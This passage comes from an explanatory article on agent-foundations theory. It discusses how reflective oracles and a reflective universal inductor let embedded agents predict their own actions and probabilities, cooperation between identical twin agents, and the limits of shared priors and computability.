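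The result depends on the prior. With α still at 0.1, if more than a ninth of the pool were policies that always defect against a defector, the probability of facing a copy would never reach 1/2, and the twins would defect forever. Meulemans and colleagues argue for a large α because the description of a universe with two identical agents is roughly half as long as that of a universe with two different agents of similar complexity, so a prior that favours simple hypotheses should give it more weight.

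Self-prediction makes cooperation possible here, but doesn't settle whether cooperating is rational. Meulemans and colleagues choose to condition on acts partly because this allows cooperation, and partly because it matches how large AI models make predictions. Neither reason answers the causal decision theorist's objection that the agent can't affect its copy's choice, just as it can't affect the contents of the opaque box in Newcomb's problem. Agents that don't include themselves in their model can also learn to cooperate if they falsely believe that their move causes the other player to copy it. An embedded agent can expect the two moves to match without this false belief.

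### Predicting one's own probabilities

Predicting an action is easier than predicting the beliefs behind it. The worried organiser can be sure that she will book the hall without knowing whether she will give rain a probability of 0.5 or 0.9. The convergence results above are about actions and observations, so they do not directly show whether an agent can predict its own probabilities.

Meulemans and colleagues designed another oracle for that purpose, the reflective universal inductor. Its predictor is a weighted average of the predictions of many programs, and these programs can query the oracle about whether the predictor gives the next digit of a sequence a probability greater than p. A program can estimate that probability to any accuracy by repeatedly halving the range of possible values, so ten queries narrow it to a range about a thousandth wide. An agent that uses this predictor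 for its own beliefs can therefore estimate what it would believe after observations it hasn't made.

This requires all the agents to share one prior. It also limits the number of calls each program may make for each digit it outputs, so the agents can only approximate the best plan. Reflective oracles allow different priors and unlimited calls. They can also reveal an agent's own probabilities, though less directly, because the predictor is then one of the programs that the oracle answers questions about.

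### Ideal agents and computable ones

No computer could run these general agents exactly. Some reflective oracles are limit-computable, which means a program can produce a series of guesses that approach the oracle's probabilities, though there may never be a way to tell how close the current guess is. Wyeth and colleagues think limit-computability makes it "at least distantly plausible" that something like a reflective oracle could exist in the real world.

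They find it harder to justify the assumption that all players use the same oracle. If one driver used the oracle that makes everyone keep left and another used the oracle that makes everyone keep right, each would confidently mispredict the other. Meulemans and colleagues list this as a limitation of their own theory too, since a shared oracle amounts to an agreement worked out in advance.

Much less is known about agents that a computer could run. The repeated game between twins needs no oracle, because the policy the agents end up following is simple enough to be among their hypotheses. Meulemans and colleagues expect practical approximations, such as neural networks that predict both actions and observations, to lack a grain of truth, and they leave open how accurate the agents' predictions would be without one. Logical inductors are computable and can reason about their own probabilities,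 but the theorems about them cover only beliefs, not how to act. An oracle also lets an agent find out what an equally powerful successor will do, so the results that rely on one don't address the Vingean principle, which concerns successors whose choices the agent can't predict.
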